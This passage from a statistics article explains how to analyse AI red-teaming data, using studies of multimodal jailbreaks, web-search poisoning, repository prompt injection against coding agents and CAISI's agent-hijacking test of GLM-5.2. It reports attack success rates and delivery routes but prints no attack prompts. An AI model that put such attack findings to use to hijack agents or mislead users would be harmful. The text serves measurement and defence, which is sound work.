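They were almost certainly the raters. The main text mentions "annotators" at this point, and the fit statistics support this reading. The published log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data, is −16,515. If the data were the 2,904 responses, a model that gave every outcome a 50% chance would have a log-likelihood of 2,904 × ln 0.5, or −2,013. The fitted model's log-likelihood can't be lower than that of such a model, so −16,515 requires at least 23,800 observations, and only the individual ratings are that numerous.

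The regression therefore has no term for the 26 writers, even though prompts by the same writer probably resemble each other. Some writers may also have been raters. The study excluded people's ratings of responses to their own prompts, and it has 1,960 fewer ratings than it would if all 17 raters had scored every response. The exclusions would account for exactly that gap if the raters had written 490 of the 726 prompts, since each prompt was given to four models.

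### The mixed-effects model, term by term

Let p be the probability that a particular rater judges an attack successful. The model is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + model + modality + model × modality + strategy + harm + execution + u + v

u ~ Normal(0, 3.67), one value per prompt

v ~ Normal(0, 0.43), one value per rater

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The terms on the right are:

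- **β₀**, the log odds for a reference case: an image prompt sent to GPT-4o, with a reference category for each of the remaining terms
- **model**, the difference between each other model and GPT-4o
- **modality**, the difference between text-only and image prompts
- **model × modality**, an interaction, which allows that difference to vary between models
- **strategy**, **harm** and **execution**, which adjust for the attack strategy, the kind of harm and the way the prompt combines image and text
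- **u**, how much easier or harder a prompt is than average
- **v**, how readily a rater calls responses harmful

All the terms except u and v are fixed effects. Each category gets its own coefficient, because the study is about these particular models and strategies. The effects of prompts and raters are random, because the study doesn't need a separate estimate for each one and the results should apply to other prompts and raters too. The model therefore assumes that their effects follow a normal distribution and estimates its variance. A model with both kinds of effect is called "mixed".

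The random effects also help give each comparison a suitable standard error. The Pixtral coefficient has a standard error of only 0.07, partly because Pixtral and GPT-4o received the same prompts, so u cancels out of the comparison. The difference between two attack strategies has a standard error of 0.41, because each prompt uses only one strategy, so chance differences between prompts remain.

The coefficient for text-only prompts also has a standard error of 0.07. This suggests that both prompts in a pair share one value of u. If each prompt had its own value, the standard error would be at least √(2 × 3.67/363), or 0.14.

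### What the variances mean

A logistic model is equivalent to one in which each rating has a hidden continuous score and counts as a success when that score is above zero. The random noise in the score has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. Adding the variances for prompts (3.67) and raters (0.43) gives a total of 7.39, excluding the fixed effects. Prompts account for 50% of this total and raters for 6%.

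The standard deviation between prompts is √3.67, or 1.92. A prompt one standard deviation easier than average has e^1.92, or 6.8, times the odds of success. For GPT-4o with image prompts, the model predicts a success rate of 2.1% for a typical prompt, 13% for a prompt one standard deviation easier, and 50% for a prompt two standard deviations easier. A rater one standard deviation stricter than average would raise the 2.1% to only 4.0%. A similar study would gain more precision from adding prompts than from adding raters.

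The 50% is an intra-cluster correlation on the hidden scale. The design-effect formula uses the correlation between the observed zeros and ones, which is lower. For GPT-4o with image prompts, the same variances imply a correlation of about 0.22 between the observed outcomes.

### An odds ratio of 107 for one prompt and 18 on average

The coefficient for Pixtral is 4.67 in the tables but 4.27 in the accompanying text. The text's value would give an odds ratio of 72, and the tables' value gives e^4.67, or 107. This is a conditional odds ratio, meaning that for a given prompt and rater, the odds of success against Pixtral are 107 times the odds against GPT-4o. The raw success rates, 61% for Pixtral and 8% for GPT-4o, give a population-average odds ratio of only 18.

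Both can be right. An invented example with one hard prompt and one easy prompt shows why:

| Prompt | System A | System B | Odds ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 9.1% | 50.0% | 10 | 40.9 points |
| Easy | 50.0% | 90.9% | 10 | 40.9 points |
| Average | 29.5% | 70.5% | 5.7 | 40.9 points |

System B has ten times the odds of failing on each prompt, but only 5.7 times the odds when failure probabilities are first averaged across prompts. The two ratios differ even without bias or sampling error because odds are a nonlinear function of probability, so the odds of an average probability are not the average of the odds. The average of the per-prompt risk differences, however, equals the difference between the average risks.

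The gap between conditional and average odds ratios grows with the variance of the random effects. A standard approximation is

average coefficient ≈ conditional coefficient / √(1 + 0.346 × total random-effect variance)

In this study the total is 3.67 + 0.43 = 4.10, so the divisor is 1.56. The coefficient shrinks from 4.67 to 3.00 and the odds ratio from 107 to 20, which is close to the 18 from the raw rates.

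The risk ratio is smaller still. Attacks with images succeeded 7.6 times as often against Pixtral as against GPT-4o (61% compared with 8%). Reading the odds ratio of 107 as "107 times as likely" would overstate the risk ratio by a factor of 14. For a given odds ratio, the risk ratio also depends on the baseline rate. With an average odds ratio of 20, a rate of 5% for GPT-4o would have implied a rate of about 51% for Pixtral and a risk ratio of about 10.

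### From a fitted model to a risk difference

A mixed-effects model can also produce average success rates, which are easier to interpret than odds ratios:

1. Take every prompt in the data and set the model to Pixtral, leaving everything else unchanged.
2. Draw many values of u and v from their normal distributions, calculate the success probability for each draw, and average the results.
3. Do the same with the model set to GPT-4o.
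4. Subtract one average from the other.

Repeating the whole procedure, including the fitting, on resampled prompts gives an interval for the difference.

A common shortcut sets u and v to zero instead of averaging over them. This gives the success rate for a typical prompt, which can be far from the average rate. The next table compares the two. The typical rates come from the paper, and the averages come from applying the approximation above to the paper's published log odds.

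| Model and prompts | Typical prompt | Average over prompts | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, text | 19% | 28% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, image | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | 5% | 13% | 14% |
| Qwen VL Plus, image | 43% | 45% | 45% |
| Qwen VL Plus, text | 21% | 30% | 32% |
| Pixtral, image | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Pixtral, text | 73% | 66% | 64% |

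The averages are all within about two points of the raw rates. For image prompts, the risk difference between Pixtral and GPT-4o is 55 points on average and 68 points for a typical prompt.

The typical prompt succeeds against GPT-4o with an image 2% of the time, but a minority of prompts that succeed much more often raises the average to 8%. Van Doren and Ford describe the typical rates as the probability that a model "will break", and a reader who treated the 2% as an attack success rate would understate that rate by a factor of four. The statistical name for these figures, "estimated marginal means", is also confusing, because they average over the fixed categories, such as strategies, but not over prompts or raters.

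### Coefficients that apply to one category only

The coefficient of 4.67 applies only to image prompts, because the model includes an interaction and image prompts are its reference category. For text-only prompts, adding the interaction term of −2.21 gives a coefficient of 2.46 and a conditional odds ratio of about 12, compared with 107 for image prompts. In the raw rates, the risk ratio between Pixtral and GPT-4o falls from 7.6 with images to 2.1 with text.

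Van Doren and Ford themselves misdescribe one such coefficient. They report that text-only prompts were more successful "overall", with a coefficient of 2.39 (an odds ratio of 11), but this is the result for GPT-4o, the reference model. Averaged over all four models, the published log odds for text-only and multimodal prompts differ by only 0.69, an odds ratio of 2.0. For Qwen VL Plus the coefficient is 2.39 − 3.39 = −1.00, so prompts with images were more successful. Van Doren and Ford do add that the advantage of text shrank or reversed for the other models.

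Choosing a different reference category would change all these coefficients but none of the model's predictions, which is another reason to report predicted rates.

### The missing term for responses

About 16 people rated each response, and they largely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80. But the regression has no random effect for the individual response, so it treats ratings of the same response as independent once it has accounted for the prompt, the rater and the fixed effects.

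This makes the error bars too short. The published interval for Pixtral's odds ratio runs from 92 to 123. If each of the 363 image responses per model counts only once, the standard error of the logarithm of the raw odds ratio is about 0.22, three times the published 0.07. The interval around the raw odds ratio of 18 then runs from 12 to 28. This comparison is rough, because the two odds ratios are on different scales and the second calculation ignores that the prompts were the same.

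Pixtral was clearly more vulnerable than GPT-4o on either calculation. But in the regression, Claude was also significantly less vulnerable than GPT-4o to image prompts (p < 0.001). Their raw rates of 7% and 8% correspond to about 25 and 29 responses out of 363. A difference of four responses is weak evidence that the models differ, even if many people rated each response.

### GEE, step by step

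Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced GEE in 1986. The method models average rates directly and treats the resemblance between results in a cluster as a nuisance to allow for. It has four steps:

1. **Write a model for the average.** For this study, it could be ln[p / (1 − p)] = γ₀ + model + modality + model × modality. There is no u or v, and p is the success rate over all prompts and raters.
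2. **Choose a working correlation.** This is a guess about how results in the same cluster are related. The "independence" option assumes no correlation, and the "exchangeable" option assumes the same correlation between every pair.
3. **Fit the model.** The software starts with ordinary logistic regression, estimates the correlation from the residuals (the differences between observed and predicted results), and refits the model with weights that take the correlation into account. It repeats this until the coefficients settle.
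4. **Calculate robust standard errors.** These are cluster-robust standard errors, calculated from the residuals.

In symbols, the third step solves

Σ over clusters Dᵢᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

where yᵢ contains the results in cluster i, pᵢ their predicted probabilities, Vᵢ their variances and assumed correlations, and Dᵢ the rate at which each prediction changes with each coefficient.

If the model for the average is right and there are many clusters, the coefficients and standard errors are reliable even when the working correlation is wrong. A working correlation close to the true one only makes the estimates more precise. With few clusters, the standard errors tend to be too small.

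With the independence option and the short model in step 1, the fitted rates equal the raw rates, so GEE would give an odds ratio of about 18 for Pixtral with image prompts, whereas the mixed-effects model gives 107.

The usual form of GEE also allows only one set of clusters, but this study has both prompts and raters. A simple solution is to reduce each response's ratings to a majority verdict and then cluster by prompt. This gives 363 clusters, each with eight responses (one per combination of model and modality), and avoids counting one response 16 times. Clustering by writer would also allow for differences in writers' skill, but would leave only 26 clusters.

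Another problem arises when attackers stop as soon as they succeed, because difficult goals then contribute many failed attempts and easy goals only a few attempts. The usual GEE averages over attempts, so it gives difficult goals more weight. A red team that wants every goal to count equally has to weight the attempts to correct for this.

### Which method fits which question

An attacker with one request in mind wants to know how switching models changes that request's chance of success. A mixed-effects model estimates this conditional effect. A company that expects thousands of different requests wants to know how many will succeed, which depends on the average success rate. GEE estimates that average directly, and a mixed-effects model can do so with the extra averaging step.

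| Method | Best use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | One result from each of many unrelated prompts | Treats repeated prompts, tasks or attackers as new evidence |
| Mixed-effects logistic regression | Crossed groups, and measuring how much prompts or raters differ | Overconfident if a random effect is missing, and easy to misread as an average |
| GEE | Average effects over many separate clusters | Unreliable standard errors with few clusters |

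A mixed-effects model also relies more heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that prompts' log odds of success follow a bell curve, which would fit poorly if some prompts almost always worked and the rest almost never did. Bayesian versions add assumptions about the variances, which can help when there are few groups.

### A non-significant result and an equivalence test

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attacker can get false claims into the answers of models that search the web. They invented 56 topics, published one web page about each, and asked three models about every topic in three tones: neutral, excited and skeptical. In 31% of the 504 responses, the model repeated the page's content or linked to it.

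Nine responses about the same topic are not independent, so the regression has a random intercept for each topic. The intercepts had a variance of 1.90, which is 37% of the variance on the latent scale that the fixed effects don't explain. Some topics were therefore much easier to exploit than others, for reasons the study's categories didn't capture.

Neither the choice of model nor the tone had a significant effect. On its own, this could mean that the effects were small or that the study was too small to detect them, so Guerra and colleagues added an equivalence test. They checked whether the 90% interval for each effect lay entirely within a chosen margin, such as a twofold change in the odds. For Google's Gemini, the published coefficient implies an odds ratio of 1.23 with a 90% interval from about 0.94 to 1.61. This lies within the twofold margin (0.5 to 2) but not the 1.5-fold margin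 (0.67 to 1.5). All the models and tones passed the test at twofold, but only some passed at 1.5-fold.

The result is weaker than it may appear because the test compares each model with the average of the three. One model could have twice the average odds and another half, a fourfold difference, and both would still pass.

The regression also has no interaction between the model and the web page's visibility, though the raw rates suggest that it should. For pages on a long-established site, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with Gemini and 38% with ChatGPT. For pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google's search index, the rates were 14% and 43%. These differences are in opposite directions, so they mostly cancel in the average. Users rarely know what kind of site an answer came from, so the practical conclusion that switching models offers little protection may still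 hold.

Some of the published intervals are also too narrow. The study tested the effect of optimising a page for AI search by comparing 46 optimised topics with 10 that were not. Given the variance between topics, the standard error of the optimisation coefficient should be at least 0.24, but the published interval implies 0.13. The researchers fitted the model with a fast approximation that often understates uncertainty, and they warn that their estimates may be sensitive to this choice. With a standard error of 0.24, page optimisation would still pass the twofold test but no longer pass the 1.5-fold test.

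### When a category has no successes

None of the 135 responses about the least visible pages used the attacker's content, yet the regression gives this category a coefficient of −4.10 with an interval from −4.61 to −3.58. The data can't justify such a precise figure. When a group has no successes, any finite coefficient predicts a success rate above zero, so a lower coefficient always fits better and the best-fitting value is minus infinity. The published value is finite only because the fitting method includes prior assumptions that pull coefficients towards zero.

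Software without such assumptions usually stops at a large negative coefficient with an enormous standard error. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error can then suggest no significant difference, even between 0 successes in 313 and 99 in 313. GEE and ordinary logistic regression have the same problem.

Those two counts come from *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), who sent 313 harmful requests to five models with various images. They summarised their experiments using mixed-effects models with a random intercept for each prompt. The standard deviations of the intercepts were 0.76 and 0.64, much lower than the 1.92 in the multimodal study. Because prompts varied so little, the conditional and average coefficients differ by only 7 to 10%.

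Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 32% of the time when the images were unrelated photographs and never when they contained random noise, which produced a very large contrast in the regression. Chen and colleagues checked the logs and found that the provider's interface had blocked all 313 requests with noise, so the model had not refused any of them. Without this check, the contrast could have suggested that noise makes the model extremely cautious.

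The blocking affected other comparisons as well:

| Images sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Requests blocked | ASR, all requests | ASR, requests not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0% | no data |
| Unrelated photographs | 4% | 32% | 33% |
| Scenes related to the request | 42% | 22% | 38% |

Related scenes were less effective than unrelated photographs across all requests, but more effective among requests that passed the filter. The rate across all requests describes the service as users encounter it. Neither rate isolates the model's behaviour, because the filter may have removed the requests that were most or least likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about Claude from these results.

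Methods such as Firth's penalised regression or a Bayesian prior can keep the coefficient for an all-zero category finite by pulling extreme estimates back, but the result then depends partly on the penalty or prior. Reporting the rate for that category separately is often clearer. For 0 successes in 313, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.2%, if the requests are independent. Chen and colleagues reported differences in rates as their main effect sizes because odds ratios are unstable when a model refuses nearly everything.

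### Ordinary regression on repeated tasks

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the phrasing of a user's request affects how vulnerable a coding agent is to malicious code planted in a software repository. They ran the agent 96 times on each of 20 repositories, covering every combination of four tasks, four request styles, three agent configurations and two versions of the attack. They could evaluate 1,917 of the 1,920 runs.

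The researchers fitted an ordinary logistic regression. Its standard errors allow the variance to differ between runs but still treat all the runs as independent. The model has no random effect or clustering for repositories, so it doesn't account for repeated tasks. GEE with an independence working correlation would give the same coefficients, so only the error bars are in question. The researchers also didn't repeat runs under identical conditions to measure the agent's own randomness.

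In the study, attacks succeeded less often with terse, underspecified requests than with baseline requests, with an odds ratio of 0.71 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.98. Every repository appeared with every style, so differences in overall vulnerability between repositories largely cancel. But the effect of terseness may also vary between repositories. If so, a claim about other repositories rests on 20 clusters. Replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.09, the usual value for 20 clusters, alone widens the interval to 0.50 to 1.01.

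The regression also compared three styles with the baseline, which made a false positive more likely than it would have been with a single comparison. Zhu and colleagues had chosen those three from 15 candidates because they produced the most distinctive attack results in a preliminary experiment on part of the same benchmark. Effects selected in this way tend to look larger than they are.

The differences between tasks are much more certain. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the agent had to run tests and in 8.6% when it had to fix a bug. Each rate comes from 24 runs on each of the 20 repositories. Even if the intra-cluster correlation were 0.5, giving a design effect of 12.5, the Wilson intervals would not overlap. They would run from 31% to 61% for running tests and from 3% to 22% for fixing a bug.

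## Hierarchical Bayesian models when groups are small or unlabelled

A red team often has only a few results for each technique. If a new technique works in 2 of 5 tries, its observed attack success rate is 40%, but the Wilson interval runs from 12% to 77%. Results for other techniques can make the estimate more precise. If most other techniques work about 10% of the time, the 40% is probably partly luck, and the best estimate is between 10% and 40%.

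Partial pooling estimates each group's rate from both its own results and those of the other groups. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of when to end a test early, places it between complete pooling, which gives every group the same rate, and no pooling, which estimates each group from its own results alone. Hierarchical Bayesian models apply partial pooling to many groups at once. They start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the test, and update it with the results to get a posterior distribution.

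### Pulling 2 successes in 5 toward the average

The basic formula is a weighted average:

pooled estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = variance between techniques / (variance between techniques + sampling variance)

A technique's estimated success rate stays closer to its own observed rate if techniques differ a lot or if the technique has many results. *PEBS* (2026) applies this formula to people who rate AI responses.

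Suppose the other techniques average 10%, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 0.01. For techniques like these, p(1 − p) averages 0.08, so a rate measured from five tries has a sampling variance of 0.08/5, or 0.016. The weight on the technique's own observed rate of 40% is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.016), or 0.385, and the pooled estimate is 0.385 × 40% + 0.615 × 10%, or 21.5%. Pooling moves the estimate 18.5 points, 62% of the way to the average.

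A beta distribution gives the same answer. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this distribution by its mean and strength, which acts as a count of earlier tries. A mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points correspond to a strength of 8, so the prior counts as 0.8 successes in 8 tries. Adding 2 successes in 5 tries gives 2.8 in 13, an estimated rate of 21.5%. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 95% probability if the model and prior are right, runs from about 5% to 47%.

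| Result | Standard deviation between techniques | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 5 points | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 10 points | 38% | 21.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 20 points | 80% | 34.0% |
| 20 of 50 | 10 points | 86% | 35.9% |
| 0 of 5 | 10 points | 38% | 6.2% |

The answer depends heavily on the spread between techniques, which the red team has to estimate. That is feasible with forty techniques but not with two or three. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) simulated a related problem, combining repeated guesses from only two language models. When the method had to estimate the spread between models, its 90% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with one guess per model and 68% with ten. When the method was given the true spread, the intervals contained the true value 90% of the time.

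Partial pooling reduces the average error over all techniques, but an attacker cares most about the best one. If the technique in the example really works 40% of the time, pooling has almost halved its estimated rate. A red team can publish the raw counts alongside the pooled estimates and run more tries of any technique that looks unusually strong, because after 50 tries pooling would hardly change its estimate.

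### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has built a framework and free software for hierarchical Bayesian models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes test results as a hierarchy in which repeated attempts are grouped by question, questions by subdomain, and subdomains by domain. The model pulls the estimates at one level toward the average of the level above.

Luettgau and colleagues first tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Ordinary 95% intervals for the same data run from about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so the hierarchical model made almost no difference here. They write that ordinary standard errors were much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals and could make readers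 overconfident, but a 95% interval is about four standard errors long by construction.

The overall score changed more. The average over all questions was about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate was midway between the two domains. A plain average of the two domain scores, 65.5%, also weights them equally, so this benefit doesn't require a Bayesian model.

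In a second test, Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four sets of questions. They found the same two differences with the hierarchical model as with ordinary t-tests, both in favour of GPT-4o. Each set had at least 257 questions, and pooling has little effect on groups of that size.

The third test was closer to red teaming with few tries. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for agents, about ten times per task and setting. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Luettgau and colleagues found that a statistical model with a separate success rate for each task, drawn from a beta distribution, predicted the results better than one without separate rates. They also found that more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

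*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, the HiBayES team's 2026 follow-up, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples questions, and the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups. On the agent test, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. The two methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they don't.

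Fourfold stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't show that the estimates are more accurate, because a strong prior makes estimates stable even when it pulls them toward the wrong value. Testing accuracy would require simulated data with known effects or a much larger test for comparison.

### Inferring clusters from the wording of prompts

HiBayES needs to know which results belong together. Red teams often collect prompts from several places without recording which are variants of each other. A method first posted in October 2025 infers the groups from the text. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, describe it in a revised version. The method works as follows:

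1. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. Draw a possible number of clusters from a prior centred on about half the number of prompts.
3. Group the prompts into that many clusters by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings.
4. Estimate one success rate for each cluster, and average the clusters with equal weight.
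5. Repeat this for many possible numbers of clusters, giving more weight to those that fit the observed successes better.

If eight near-copies of one prompt all succeed and two unrelated prompts both fail, the simple success rate is 80%. Weighting the three clusters equally gives about 33%, because the eight copies count once. This weighting changes the estimand as well as the error bar. It makes sense if each cluster represents one kind of attack and all kinds matter equally, but it doesn't reflect how often each kind occurs in use.

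Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. They sent every prompt 25 times to two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. The next table compares the method's mean absolute error with that of a simple average over all prompts.

| Attack aims to elicit | Prompts | Reduction in error, Mamba | Reduction in error, Pythia |
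|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal control codes | 58 | 73% | 41% |
| Unrelated text during endless repetition | 36 | 37% | 28% |
| Obedience to instructions hidden in a translation task | 64 | 5% | 20% |
| Names of software packages that don't exist | 64 | 25% | 20% |

The published range of 4 to 73% also covers two Bayesian baselines, one that put all prompts in a single cluster and one that gave each prompt its own. These figures evidently describe errors in predicting individual held-out prompts, not errors in the overall success rate. When some prompts nearly always work and others nearly never do, a single average predicts almost all of them badly, and knowing a prompt's cluster helps a lot. The researchers also spread the clusters across the held-out parts of the data, so the test shows how well the method predicts new variants of familiar attacks but gives little evidence about new kinds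 of attack.

For the control-code attacks, the choice of clusters even affected which model looked more vulnerable:

| Model | Simple average | Inferred clusters | Clusters labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 31% | 26% | 20% |
| Pythia | 21% | 24% | 23% |

Mamba looks clearly worse in the first column and slightly better in the last. The human labels predicted held-out prompts slightly less well than the inferred clusters did, so the labels aren't necessarily right. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest that rigid groups may work poorly when it is unclear which prompts are independent.

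The method also narrowed some intervals, which is surprising for a correction for clustering. Mamba's interval for control codes shrank from 22–40% to 24–28%. The new interval covers uncertainty about the success rates of the clusters in the test, and 25 responses per prompt can make that uncertainty very small. It doesn't account for other clusters that the test could have included. If 58 prompts formed ten clusters whose rates had a standard deviation of 40 points, the choice of clusters alone would contribute 40/√10, or 12.6 points, to the standard error for a wider population.

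In this model, prompts in the same cluster share one attack success rate. Each cluster's rate has a separate uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The model therefore has no partial pooling between clusters, even though it is called hierarchical.

### NIST's mixed models for 22 language models

In NIST's February 2026 report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They used mixed-effects models to estimate generalized accuracy, which, unlike benchmark accuracy, extends beyond the fixed questions in a benchmark.

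The mixed models hardly changed the scores, but they did change the error bars. NIST compares three methods on GPQA-Diamond:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average over questions | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average that uses repeated trials, without regression | Valid | Narrower |
| Mixed-effects model | Not shown | Narrowest |

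The simple interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. Mixed models are more precise because they make more assumptions about the data. Keller and colleagues found the mixed models' estimates correct in simulations, and NIST adds that the model must be well specified.

Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, the language models averaged about 83% on both a data table task and a logical fallacy task. Their results varied more between questions on the table task and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacy task. For attacks, the same separation would indicate how much an attacker gains from repeated tries.

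### What carries over to attack data

HiBayES and NIST AI 800-3 used tests of ability, not attacks. The same mathematics applies to attacks, because an attack result is also a zero or a one and belongs to a prompt, a technique and a category. The size of the gains may differ, though, because attack success rates are often close to zero, attackers adapt, and a judge may confuse a harmless answer with a harmful one. Llewellyn and colleagues used attacks, but on two models much smaller than those companies deploy today.

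*Same Model, Different Weakness* fitted a Bayesian mixed-effects model to 52,272 ratings of attacks on four larger models, including GPT-5. The log odds of success had a standard deviation of 1.74 between prompts, so a prompt one standard deviation easier than average had 5.7 times the odds of success. The study used random effects for prompts and raters but a separate fixed effect for each attack strategy, so it did not pool estimates across strategies. Pooling was less necessary because each of the six main strategies had at least 33 prompts.

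### Objections and replies

**The prior can determine the result.** Luettgau and colleagues reply that researchers state their priors openly, so others can criticise them, and that simulating data from a prior shows whether it is reasonable. Their own example shows why this check matters, because their prior for the standard deviation between domains put about 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, although the coding and reasoning scores were 1.8 apart on that scale. They had thousands of answers, which outweighed the prior, but five tries would be too few to do so. With an average rate of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.2, the technique with 2 successes in 5 would get an estimate of about 11%.

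Even a uniform prior can raise the estimated success rate noticeably when attacks rarely succeed. With no successes in 25 tries, the estimate is 1/27, or 3.7%. This is why the baseline that treated every prompt as its own cluster put the success rate of the software-package attacks at 7%, compared with 4% in the raw data. Llewellyn and colleagues found that their results changed little under other diffuse priors but did change under strongly informative ones. Red teams should repeat the analysis with several priors and report how much the estimates change.

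**The model's assumptions may be wrong.** Partial pooling toward an average works poorly if techniques fall into two separate groups, one strong and one weak. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution did not fit attack results in which some harmful goals succeeded on nearly every try and others only rarely. One response is to compare several models on held-out data, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did in a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. It fitted models with and without partial pooling across five tasks, chose a pooled one by cross-validation, and converted its results into risk ratios. Even the best candidate may fit poorly. Simulating results from it and comparing them with the real ones can reveal this.

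**A Bayesian analysis is harder for outsiders to audit.** Anyone with the data can check a cluster-robust standard error in a spreadsheet. A Bayesian model usually requires a program that draws thousands of random samples from the posterior, and those samples may not represent it accurately. HiBayES includes standard checks for this, such as running four separate chains of samples and confirming that they agree. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which used partial pooling on 29,923 results from 54 models, reports its priors, software settings and checks in an appendix.

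Publishing these details makes errors easier to find. *Same Model, Different Weakness* describes its prior as giving negligible probability to effects beyond ±4 on the log-odds scale, but the stated prior, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, gives them about 5%. The difference hardly matters with so much data.

**Partial pooling doesn't require a random sample of techniques.** Red teams don't have one, because they choose techniques that are well known, new or easy to run. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate needs a stated set of goals and conditions for the attacker, and a bell curve of techniques doesn't supply one. Partial pooling requires exchangeability, which means that the red team has no prior reason to expect one technique to be stronger than another. If the team knows that five techniques are old and five are new, it can let the two groups have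 different averages.

This reply justifies better estimates for the techniques in the test, but not predictions about techniques that attackers will invent next year.

### Comparison with simpler methods

| Method | Five tries per technique | Very few techniques | Needs labelled groups | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson interval with adjusted sample size | Wide interval for each technique | Uncertain adjustment | Yes | By hand |
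| Cluster-robust standard error | Doesn't improve separate estimates | Often too small | Yes | Spreadsheet |
| Cluster bootstrap | Doesn't improve separate estimates | Often unreliable | Yes | Short program |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Borrows from other techniques | Depends on the prior | Yes | Needs priors, code and diagnostics |
| Inferred clusters | Borrows from similar prompts | Omits uncertainty about other clusters | No | Needs the embeddings and code too |

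The Bayesian models are most useful when a red team wants an estimate for each of many techniques and has few results for some of them. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same case for benchmarks where some tasks have far fewer questions than others. Sample sizes also become uneven when a team saves money by stopping tests early for techniques with clear results.

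When every technique has many results, pooling barely changes the estimates. In the earlier example of ten techniques with 100 tries each, one succeeded 60% of the time and nine succeeded 2% of the time. Pooling with a beta distribution fitted to those rates lowers the 60% estimate only to 59.4%.

Simpler methods can borrow some of these ideas. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples people and then the texts within each person. It is more conservative than the cluster bootstrap, which keeps all of a person's texts. The study also tests a version that adds one invented person to the data, which acts much like a weak prior. For a red team, techniques or attackers would take the place of people. If the goal is only to estimate the average success rate over well-labelled groups, one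 of these bootstraps or a cluster-robust standard error is easier to defend to an outside reader than a full Bayesian model.

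## Zero successful attacks in the test of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a test of agent hijacking in which no publicly available attack succeeded. The usual error bar doesn't measure the uncertainty when there are no successes. How much the result proves depends on how many independent attempts CAISI made and how strong the attacks were.

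### Public attacks and tailored attacks

CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated workspace. It tested four attacker tasks and three delivery routes for the malicious instructions: emails, calendar events and documents. For each of these 12 combinations, it selected the most effective of 31 public attacks against each model. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The assessment doesn't state how many times CAISI ran them.

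CAISI also used an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. The experiment covered one attacker task and one route, with five independent runs of the search. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of the search than the other downloadable models but fewer than the closed American models, which implies that tailored attacks eventually succeeded against it.

CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' additional safeguards switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other downloadable models without any, as someone hosting them might. The test therefore compares systems as people would use them and doesn't isolate the models themselves.

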